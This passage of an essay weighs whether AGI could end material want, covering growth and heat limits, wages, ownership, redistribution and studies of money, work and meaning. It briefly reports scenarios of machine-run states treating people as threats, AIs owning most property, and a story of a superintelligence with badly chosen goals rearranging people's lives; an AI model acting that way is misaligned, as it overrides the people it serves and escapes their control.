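Binder has a sensible explanation for why these rates are so far above today's. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots ended the shortage of workers, factory owners could profitably reinvest far more.

The tables have a respectable record. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. But that economy had human workers and familiar products, and nobody has tested the method on an economy that copies itself.

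Growth would also start slowly, because hardly any robot factories exist yet. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests all its output while the old economy adds a fixed share of its own output each year. If the automated sector would double yearly by itself, total output doubles after

*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g* years,

where *g* is 0.69, the continuous growth rate that gives a yearly doubling, *k* is the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output, and *s* is the share invested. With *k* at 3 and *s* at 5 per cent, the first doubling takes 5.4 years. Investing 20 per cent shortens it only to 3.5.

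Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive during those years, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. This is a problem for premise 2, because housing could become more expensive for poor families after AGI arrives.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would take 17 years at one doubling every five years. Ending material want would require much less than that living standard. Advocates of abundance therefore don't need Binder's growth rates, let alone weekly doubling. If growth were five times slower than he thinks, premise 2 would take longer to come true, but it wouldn't be refuted.

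### What could slow the build-out

Declining ore quality would hardly change the growth rate. Miners dig the best ores first, and Binder calculates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Oil is a more serious problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate, which is why the table includes a row for solar and nuclear power.

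The main limit on growth would then be how fast solar power could expand. With present technology, a solar-powered electricity industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Binder thinks that much lighter panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could cut the industry's doubling time to between ten days and a month. Some of the parts are not yet made on a large scale, and he admits that robots and computer chips might limit growth instead, because their supply chains are long.

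Readers of Binder's technical series objected that the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that are very hard to make, and that doubling the number of these machines every year could be impossible at first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by building more plants at once, though he said he had not studied the question in detail. His answer is reasonable for an economy that has had time to adjust, but less so for the first few years.

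Factories also take time to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most take one to two years. If investments doubled every year, money tied up in a two-year project could have quadrupled elsewhere, so delays would cost far more than they do now. Binder hopes that robot crews working around the clock will finish a factory in three to six months.

Governments could stop robots from building at all by refusing permits. Binder argues that some state or country would always allow them to build, because doing so would soon make it far richer and better armed than its neighbours. That is a strong argument that regulation could not prevent an industrial explosion everywhere, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a house in a city that bans new ones. Clothes and medicines can be imported from a permissive country, but homes, hospitals and power lines have to be built where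 people live.

Real-world testing barely affects Binder's figures, because he assumes no new inventions, but it matters a good deal for medicine. More laboratory robots would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. AGI could choose better drugs to test, and perhaps find early signs of whether they work, but cheap cures for diseases that nobody can treat today would probably arrive later than cheap clothes.

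Machines might never learn some jobs, and in the weak-link models a few such jobs can hold back everything else. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is twice the increase he thinks would make everyone as well off as a wealthy American. His argument assumes that these workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is as skilled as brain surgery.

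### The state of general-purpose robots

Robots are the least proven part of the plan. Binder reports that they can now fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can direct robot arms, drones and robot dogs. These abilities are far short of what a robot would need to replace a plumber.

Like Pueyo and Shulman, he thinks what's missing is intelligence, and he has better evidence for this than most advocates. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them today. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In all these cases a human mind does skilled work through a crude mechanical hand, so an equally able computer mind should be able to do the same. The examples do not prove that thousands of such machines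 could run all day for years without constant repairs.

Price is less of a worry. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000, although Binder puts the present cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. One that cost $200,000 and did a third as much work would take a little over two years, and companies buy plenty of machines that take longer.

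### The heat limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace, a robot or a computer. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so today's waste heat is a tiny addition. At 60 times today's energy use, waste heat would reach 1,200 terawatts, or 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight.

Earth has to become warmer to radiate 1 per cent more heat. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature must rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 degrees above absolute zero, which makes the increase about 0.7 °C. Extra water vapour and melting ice would amplify it. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 3 °C. The waste heat would add 2.4 watts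 per square metre, so the total warming would be nearer 2 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

| Annual growth in energy use | Doubling time | Years to 60 times today's use (1 per cent of absorbed sunlight) | Years to 600 times (10 per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 70 years | 411 | 643 |
| 3 per cent | 23 years | 139 | 216 |
| 10 per cent | 7.3 years | 43 | 67 |
| 100 per cent | 1 year | 5.9 | 9.2 |

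At 600 times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet by about 7 °C before any amplification. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) extends the calculation to the point where a planet loses its liquid water. They estimate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would reach that point in about 1,000 years, according to Universe Today's *Advanced civilizations will overheat their planets within 1000 years*.

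Solar power also adds heat. The sunlight would have arrived anyway, but panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, as Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains. Panels on pale desert add a good deal of heat, while panels floating on dark ocean would add very little. The 60-fold limit therefore applies in full to nuclear power and fossil fuels, and only partly to solar.

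The heat limit is no obstacle to ending material want. Shared among 8 billion people, 1,200 terawatts is 150,000 watts each, about 15 times what the average American uses today. The average American uses roughly 10,000 watts, and the world average is about 2,500. If the tenfold increase in output that Binder describes took ten times today's energy, it would use 200 terawatts and warm the planet directly by about 0.1 °C.

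This limit on energy use is an obstacle to the grander versions of abundance. Shulman's million watts per person is nearly seven times the limit. His more modest team of 300 machine workers per person would fit if each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, but Binder assumes about 1,000 watts per robot. At that rate, 150 robots per person would use the whole allowance, leaving nothing for heating, transport or industry. An economy that doubled every year would also go from ten times today's energy use to 60 times in under three years, so people would have little time to decide when to stop.

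More efficient machines would help, but only up to a point, given how close metal production already is to its physical minimum. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which growth lasts only if people do something about the waste heat.

Machines could move industry off Earth. The Sun gives out about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches this planet, and a machine in space can shed its heat without warming Earth. Computing is the easiest work to move, because its results can be sent back by radio. With no air or water to carry heat away, the machines would need large radiators. A computing centre using a billion watts would need a room-temperature panel of about 1.1 square kilometres, radiating from both sides. Heavy goods would cost more to bring back, and any energy beamed down for use on Earth would still turn into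 heat here. If the economy and its energy use kept doubling every year, demand would exceed the Sun's whole output about 38 years after reaching the heat limit.

### Economic growth so far

None of this growth has appeared in economic statistics. In their 2024 interview, Wiblin said to Shulman that growth rates had been flat or falling for about 50 years while computers improved enormously. Shulman answered that computers had so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks. He estimated that each doubling of computing power had raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15 per cent. He expects each doubling to at least double revenue as AI becomes able to replace people.

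Some economists expect AI's economic effect to stay small. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis in which a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023.

Slow growth so far neither confirms nor refutes premise 2, because both sides would have predicted it while AI only helps people with some of their tasks. Binder's method yields explosive growth only once machines can replace workers along the whole supply chain, and economists who believe in weak links also expect modest gains before then. Spending on data centres is no better as evidence, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never do anything useful. A factory whose robots built most of the next factory, at a falling price, would be much better evidence.

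## Who would receive the output

Even if robots built most of the next factory and the price of the basket of necessities fell from $1,000 to $197, a person with no income still could not buy it. Premise 3, that the output reaches everyone, therefore depends on how people would get an income once machines could do their work.

Most adults now live on wages, which make up roughly 60 per cent of income in rich economies. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how wages have spread the gains from growth. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When investors build more machines than workers can operate, the machines earn less and firms compete for workers, which raises wages. Building robots that need no workers would not raise wages in this way. Each new robot could earn nearly as much as the last, and the money would go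 to its owner.

### Wages set by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages. In his model, computers can do any job, including physical jobs through machines they control, and computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and machines eventually work on all of these tasks, sometimes alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality and crafts, may stay with people because automating it would waste computing power. In both cases, an employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to replace them with a computer.

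In the simplest version, where every kind of work is essential to growth,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of it. Total wages are *A* × *H*, and labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 10 units of computing power can replace each worker, and each unit produces $6,000 of output a year. Each worker then earns $60,000. With 1,000 units, the economy produces $12 million a year, and workers get half. With 99,000 units, output is 50 times higher, at $600 million, but each worker still earns $60,000, and workers' combined share falls to 1 per cent.

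Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If workers earned less than they produced before AGI, moving a few of them to a zone without it, where they would produce as much as they used to, would increase total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as it can, so no such move can increase output, and workers must earn at least their old wages.

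Restrepo acknowledges that the proof holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against the owners of robots. If robots worked for 43 cents an hour and a loaf cost $1.33, as in the earlier examples, a baker paid the same as a robot would need about three hours to earn a loaf, compared with ten minutes today at $25 an hour. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would also help to supply more energy and usable land. He also shows that wages and rents combined would still rise, but this would do little to help people who rent.

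Even if total wages don't fall, some workers can lose income. When computing power is the limiting factor, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually and workers to move to other ones. When software is the limiting factor, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in an occupation, and pay there drops at once.

### How unequal ownership could become

The incomes of people without assets matter more if few people own assets. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. The highest Gini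 coefficient on record for incomes in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many families' main asset is a house, and AI would not make an ordinary house more productive.

Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening after AGI. Rich people save more of their income, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small savers cannot. If large fortunes earn 20 per cent a year and small ones 15 per cent, and all the owners reinvest everything, the ratio between the fortunes doubles about every 16 years. In the past, a growing stock of machines would have lowered returns and raised wages, but if machines replace workers, nothing in the market would close the gap.

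The prospect for poor countries is worse. They have been able to catch up partly because foreign equipment and know-how can make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel think this advantage would disappear if robots could work anywhere. Natural resources could make up for only a little of this loss, because they earn roughly 5 per cent of world income and foreigners already own many of the deposits in developing countries. Most people in severe material want live in these countries, so this is a greater problem for premise 3 than inequality among Americans.

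The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income would reach zero only under extreme conditions. A machine's owner has to recover the value it loses each year and earn enough on top to make saving worthwhile. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so Albrecht suggests that it might lose 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers want another 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year. Capital can outgrow labour without limit only if new machines keep earning that much, however many already exist. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to capital.

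He is probably right that something, such as a shortage of land, would eventually stop the process. But the labour share is a poor measure of want. If it fell from 60 to 20 per cent while output rose tenfold, total wages would more than triple. And most people could still be poor with the share at 60 per cent if a few star performers earned most of the wages.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would gladly accept a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and nobody he loved had to die. He worries about inequality mainly because wealth can buy political power. He also doubts that humans would remain the owners, since AIs allowed to hold property would be the best investors.

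### One economy under two patterns of ownership

A hypothetical economy of 100 households produces $10 million a year. Wages make up 60 per cent of this, and every household earns the same wage. Ten households own all the capital equally. AGI then increases output tenfold, after adjusting for prices, and nobody can find paid work.

| Yearly income | Today | Ten times richer, ten households own all the capital | Ten times richer, a public fund owns a tenth of it |
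| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A household that owns nothing | $60,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Each of the ten owning households | $460,000 | $10 million | $9.1 million |
| Average of all households | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

The fund pays every household an equal dividend. It costs the owners 9 per cent of their new income and leaves them almost 20 times richer than they are today. A fund with 6 per cent of the capital would be enough to replace the lost wages. If Restrepo's result held and people could still earn their old wages, a household that owned nothing would get $60,000 without any fund, though it would gain nothing from the growth.

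### Britain's Industrial Revolution

British workers may have lived through a mild version of what the middle column describes. Friedrich Engels described the misery of the industrial working class in the 1840s, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period the Engels' pause in a 2009 paper of that title. According to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist (2019), output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. The rate of profit doubled, according to the paper's abstract, and wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Stevenson, who dates the pause from 1760 to 1840, points out that a typical person born near its start stopped working before the gains arrived.

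Other historians have disputed the figures for both wages and output. Gregory Clark compiled a price index that implied faster growth in living standards. Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's index and an older one by Charles Feinstein, and reports in *Pessimism preserved* that the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Nicholas Crafts raised a more serious challenge using newer data. According to a summary of his figures by ITIF (2020), an American think tank, output per worker rose 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and wages rose 12 per cent, a very small gap.

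In the published version of his study, Crafts (2022) finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but grew more slowly against the prices of what they bought. A weaver's pay could therefore buy more cloth without buying much more bread. In an earlier version, he concludes that anyone seeking an example of technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) nevertheless finds that average real wages were flat from 1770 to 1840.

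Neither man's figures show workers gaining much in those decades. Allen argues that owners took most of the gains. If Crafts is right that there were few gains to take, the period is a weaker precedent for AGI, which is supposed to bring enormous gains. The precedent is also too hopeful in one respect. Allen thinks wages recovered once investors had built enough capital to use the new technology, but those factories needed workers, and factories run by AGI would not.

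### American pay and office jobs in 2026

Allen sees another long period of flat average wages and rising inequality in Britain and America since 1970. Trammell and Patel say that capital's share of income in American businesses outside farming has recently risen to as much as 44 per cent, with the rest going to workers. Capital's share of income in the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel in June 2026 that economists disagree about whether labour's share has fallen, and mentioned research suggesting that changes in accounting explain the apparent fall.

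Imas also said that researchers at Yale had found almost no effect of AI on employment, even in the occupations most exposed to it. A larger share of Americans of prime working age had jobs than at any time except around 2000. Hiring of junior programmers was somewhat below trend, but demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. He warned that some firms might lay people off just to seem to be keeping up with AI, so a company's explanation for its layoffs is weak evidence.

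AI could also harm workers gradually by pushing them into lower-paid jobs. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators between about 1920 and 1940. According to Imas, the operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. If AI did the same to office workers, few would appear in the unemployment figures, and governments might feel little pressure to help.

### Who would pay

Optimists often reply that an economy transformed by AGI would be so rich that a tiny share of its output could support everyone. Giving 8 billion people $1,000 a year each would cost $8 trillion, or 8 per cent of a world economy of about $100 trillion. If output were ten times larger and the goods that $1,000 buys today cost the same, the share would be 0.8 per cent. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would be enough, provided people were still in control and could collect it.

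But 8 per cent is already affordable, and it overstates the cost because most people can buy the basket without help. Even so, rich countries have long given well under 1 per cent of their income in aid. Growth should help by making aid more affordable, but people would still have to choose to give it.

Musk's "universal high income" could take the form of a generous universal basic income, a regular payment to every person. A negative income tax would instead top up low incomes, and Imas points out that it could start protecting people as soon as it became law. He worries, though, that people who could no longer earn a living would be at the mercy of whoever was in office.

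He sees universal basic capital as safer in this respect. The state would give everyone shares, which they would own like any other shareholder. Choosing the shares is difficult, since today's leading AI company might fail and an unknown robot maker might take its place. Trammell suggests that the government raise a broad tax and use the money to buy shares for everyone. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

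With a public wealth fund, the state keeps the shares and pays out dividends. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982. In 2016 its governor vetoed about half of that year's payment to help close a budget gap, so citizens who share a fund are less secure than citizens who each own a part of it.

All these schemes need money, and governments now raise much of theirs by taxing wages. Trammell and Patel would tax capital instead, at higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht objects that people would then save less, so firms would have fewer machines per worker and wages would fall. This is a good reason for caution only while most people live on wages.

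Owners could also move their investments abroad to avoid a capital tax, and higher returns would let them do so faster. An investor who puts all new money abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if investments earn 5 per cent a year, but less than a year if they earn 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need agreement among most countries, and that a country that stayed out might attract so much industry that the others could no longer pressure it. A consumption tax avoids some of these problems because it does not discourage saving, but it would leave the ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

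Owners cannot avoid a tax on land by moving the land abroad. Trammell and Patel note that a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn, and they consider 5 per cent of income too little to keep inequality in check. But that share would do much to end want. In the economy of 100 households, 5 per cent of the new output is $50,000 for each household, nearly as much as the lost wage. The tax would also raise more if abundance drove up rents, which is when poor people would need the money most.

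But a tax of this kind helps only the citizens of the country that collects it. A poor country without robot factories would have little to tax, and its people would depend on foreign governments for money or shares. Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax on capital. None of the schemes discussed here gives voters in a rich country a strong reason to pay for redistribution to other countries.

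### Whether people would keep their bargaining power

Khosla's condition that politics must permit abundance also applies within rich countries. Lichtenberg explains that Khosla treats producing abundance and finding the political will to share it as separate problems. Some writers go further and argue that producing abundance would make the political will to share it harder to find.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to oil wealth. Rulers who live off oil revenue can neglect their people because they don't need healthy, educated taxpayers to stay rich. Drago and Laine fear that AGI would put every government and every large company in that position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors extend the argument to the rest of society. States have had to listen to people partly because they need them as soldiers, officials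 and workers. If machines replaced people in these roles just because they were cheaper, people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling or any politician planning it.

Some historical support comes from a theory, cited by Trammell and Patel, that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. A general strike puts pressure on a government only if it stops the economy.

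The best reply is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund instead of letting a few people take it. Trammell and Patel add that, while democracy lasts, AGI should make redistribution easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, an incentive that would be unnecessary if robots did the work.

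These examples show that the curse is avoidable, but Norway still relied on Norwegian police, soldiers and civil servants, who could have refused to help a government that ignored an election. Commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AGI would weaken all these safeguards at about the same time.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that people might keep some leverage because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The commenter convincingly answers that viruses threaten human beings much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have good reason to treat a population able to make them as a danger.

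Giving people shares and secure voting rights before their work loses its value looks more promising, because they would still have the power to demand them. But shares are worth something only if courts will enforce their owners' rights. Countries could require judges, police officers and soldiers to be human, though this would be slower and more expensive. Trammell told Patel that he expects such rules to be temporary, because political systems run by AI would become much more efficient and probably outcompete the rest.

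## Whether the remaining problems would be psychological

Suppose the politics goes well and every household gets an income several times the cost of the basket of necessities. Premise 4, that people can then fill their material wants, would hold for nearly everyone. It would fail for a child whose parents spend the household's dividend on drugs, or for a woman whose husband controls the bank account. Such cases exist in rich countries now, and more output would do little for them. But they are far less common than plain poverty, so premise 4 is probably the safest of the five.

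Premise 5 is that whatever still troubles people lies in their minds, and "psychological" can cover several kinds of trouble, which money affects differently. One is unhappiness, which researchers measure by asking people about their mood and their life satisfaction, meaning how they rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Another is the feeling that life has no meaning or purpose, which even cheerful and comfortable people can have. Other troubles involve relationships, as when a brother dies or a man loves a woman who doesn't love him.

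### Money and happiness

Stevenson finds that in every country richer people are happier on average than poorer ones, and that richer countries are happier than poorer ones. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. When she compared Gallup surveys from 2019 to 2021 with countries' output per head, the correlation was roughly 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit. She finds no clear level of income at which the gains stop.

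Comparisons between countries suggest that doubling income adds about half a point. At that rate, making everyone ten times richer would raise a country's average from 5 to about 6.7, and a country that started at 7 would have to become 64 times richer to reach 10, the top of the scale. Some advocates expect more growth than that, so the pattern would have to break down at some point, but we can't tell where from today's incomes.

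Economic growth does not guarantee greater happiness. The share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has risen since the early 1990s, even though the country has become much richer. Stevenson suggests that this is partly because the extra income went mostly to people who were already rich, for whom another dollar adds little happiness. Americans also became lonelier. Their average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the decline came before the pandemic.

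Comparisons like these can't show that money itself makes people happier, because rich countries also tend to have honest courts and good hospitals, and cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries and randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the money. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compares Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of a large prize, surveyed 5 to 22 years after the draw. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studies low-income people in Texas and Illinois who received monthly payments in a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar trial in Germany.

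The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For life satisfaction among the Swedish players, one SD was 1.93 points on the 0-to-10 scale.

| | Swedish lottery | American trial | German trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,362 players | 1,000 recipients and a control group of 2,000 | 107 recipients and a control group of 1,580 |
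| Money | Prizes, with most of the evidence from those of $100,000 to $800,000 | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Paid work | Slightly less | 1 to 2 hours a week less | No fall in labour force participation |
| Life satisfaction | Up 0.037 SD per $100,000, with no sign of fading | Well-being up in the first year, then back to the control group's level | Up 0.351 SD, and still higher 18 months after the payments ended |
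| Mental health | No clear effect | No lasting effect | Up 0.306 SD |

A $100,000 prize raised a Swedish lottery player's life satisfaction by about 0.07 of a point. Spread over the rest of a winner's life, the prize adds only a little to each year's income, and Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that the effect is about as large as the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people would predict. The effects on happiness and mental health were only about a third of the expected size, and may be zero. Winners judged their lives to be better, largely because they were more content with their finances, but they did not clearly feel better from day to day. If AGI had the same effect on everyone, people might be more satisfied with their lives but about as anxious as they are now.

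Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American and German trials had different results because the German recipients got more money relative to their income and each controlled the whole sum. The American payments raised household income by 40 per cent, in households averaging three members. The German payments raised income by between 46 and 110 per cent, and the recipients all lived alone when the trial began. They saved a third of the money, slept more and spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends. Some of these changes seem to have lasted after the payments ended. The explanation is plausible, but the German group was small, at 107 people, and Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have helped.

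By contrast, the German recipients' gain in satisfaction with income shrank from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD after three years, although the payments stayed the same. This matters for premise 4 because people who get used to having enough may stop feeling that they have enough. The Swedish results are more encouraging, since winners were still more satisfied with their finances many years later.

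In all these studies, a few people became richer while their neighbours did not. A lottery winner gains rank as well as wealth, but a dividend paid to everybody would not raise anyone's rank.

### Money and meaning

Gallup asked people in 132 nations whether their lives have an important purpose or meaning. People in poor nations were more likely to say yes, although they were much less satisfied with their lives. The difference in meaning disappeared when the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener accounted for how religious people were, as Stevenson notes, so poverty itself probably adds no meaning. National income has little connection with whether people felt bored the day before or proud of something they had done.

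In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people about *ikigai*, the everyday word for what makes a life worth living. Richer people reported a little more of it, but income was linked much less strongly to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life mattered more than income. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, and that chasing more income could do harm if it leaves less time for friends, church or voluntary work.

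The German trial gives some reason to think that money can help. Recipients' sense of purpose rose by 0.25 SD compared with the control group. But more than half of that difference came from a decline in the control group, and the recipients had started with a lower sense of purpose, so some of their rise may have been a return to normal. Without adjusting for the starting point, the effect is only weakly significant.

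The recipients also kept working. Their sense of purpose therefore says little about what would happen to people whose jobs had gone.

### Life without work

The best-known study of a community without work is of Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed in 1929. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported that loans from the free library fell by half, even though the unemployed had all day to read. People stopped reading the newspaper even when it was free, and left political organisations that no longer charged them a subscription.

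*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes how the researchers hid behind a window and watched people walk down the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, but only 3 of 32 women did. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run. The book classes 70 per cent of families as resigned, 23 per cent as unbroken and 7 per cent as broken.

The Marienthal villagers were desperately poor as well as out of work. They lived on about one schilling a day, and their benefits shrank the longer they were unemployed. In Lazarsfeld's figures, unbroken villagers averaged 34 schillings a month, resigned ones 30 and broken ones 23. Despair went with low income even among people who were all out of work, so Marienthal cannot establish whether people who have plenty would fall apart without work. Jahoda and colleagues also found that even in severe want,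 villagers grew carnations and dahlias where they could have grown potatoes, because a person needs "something for the soul".

A modern experiment in the same place separates the effects of work from those of money somewhat better. In 2020 a programme began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident, and nearly all accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reports large improvements in social contact, recognition, a sense of shared purpose and the structure of people's days. Participants' incomes rose by only €153 a month, which seems too little to explain all these improvements. Kasy and Lehner's *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025) found no improvement in physical health.

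The participants were jobless in a country where most adults work, so unemployment set them apart. If nobody had a job, being unemployed would carry no shame. But a job guarantee might not work as well after AGI. The Austrian jobs were meant to be useful, and a gardener who knows that a robot could tend the park better for 43 cents an hour may find it harder to feel needed.

Retired people are a closer comparison, because they have an income without a job and nobody blames them for it. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans followed more than 8,000 Americans and found that their sense of purpose rose after retirement. The gain was concentrated among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. But most retired people can look back on decades of work, and many have grandchildren to care for, whereas a 20-year-old who never expects to be needed has neither.

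Stevenson adds the case of American housewives. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first freed little of their time, because standards of cleanliness rose. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now. But the work felt less necessary, and many women no longer saw the point of it. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Her solution was a wider range of roles, including education, civic life and paid work. By the end of the century 60 per cent of women were in the labour force, up from under a third.

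Stevenson expects something similar for office workers whose skills AI makes common, and thinks society can again create new roles. But many housewives escaped by taking jobs, which wouldn't be possible if machines did all the paid work. Civic life, study and caring for others would then have to replace much more of what people lost. That might be possible, since purpose was more closely linked to such activities than to income in the Japanese surveys.

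### Purpose when effort is unnecessary

A retired person can still grow vegetables, exercise to stay healthy and teach a grandchild to read. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left if machines did those things better too. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Under deep redundancy, most of the practical reasons for effort outside work also disappear. A pill could keep you fit without exercise, an AI could choose clothes you like more than the ones you would pick yourself, and a robot might be a more patient teacher than any grandparent.

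Bostrom does not think life would therefore be empty. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and could take that pleasure in understanding and beauty. They could also set goals that require them to do something themselves. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carries it there does not help him. Other purposes would remain because they depend on a particular person. If your sister wants you to write the speech for her wedding, a machine cannot meet her request, even by writing a better one.

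These answers work well for hobbies and families, but less well for someone who wants to cure a disease or feed a village. The value of those purposes lies in the result, which machines would already have achieved. Bostrom accepts that such weighty purposes could become scarce. Some people would feel that as a real loss, though most parents of sick children would gladly accept it in exchange for a cure.

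He also distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Drugs or brain changes might remove the feeling. John Rawls, an American philosopher, imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. The man need not be bored or unhappy, and a psychiatrist might find nothing to treat. Anyone who still thinks the man's life is missing something is describing a problem that is not psychological in the ordinary sense.

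Despite his pessimism, Yudkowsky has also described what a good outcome would look like. In essays on what he called fun theory (2008 and 2009), he argued that a better future should replace tedious work with worthwhile challenges, not remove effort altogether. One essay criticises Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machine minds run a society of great plenty and human beings hardly matter. Yudkowsky would prefer that people become more capable themselves and not live alongside such minds.

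Preserving challenges for people would mean asking a machine to hold back help it could easily give. It might leave puzzles and exploration to humans, but nobody would want it to withhold help with curing cancer, and it is not obvious where to draw the line. A challenge also might not feel real if people could end it at any moment. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging, since people train for years to run marathons even though a car could cover the distance in half an hour.

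### Grief, envy and unreturned love

Better medicine could make grief rarer by keeping people alive, but accidents would still kill some. Envy would last as long as people compared themselves with others, since positional goods would stay scarce. Unreturned love is the hardest case for a machine, because the lover wants another person's free choice. A machine could change that person's feelings, but doing so would be terrible. It could instead change the lover's feelings or create a substitute for the person they love.

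Yudkowsky wrote a short story about the last option, *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009). A superintelligence with badly chosen goals sends men and women to different planets and gives them partners made to suit them. The hero wakes up beside an ideal companion and is horrified because he loves his wife. The story works because most readers agree that he has lost something, even if the new arrangement might eventually make him happy.

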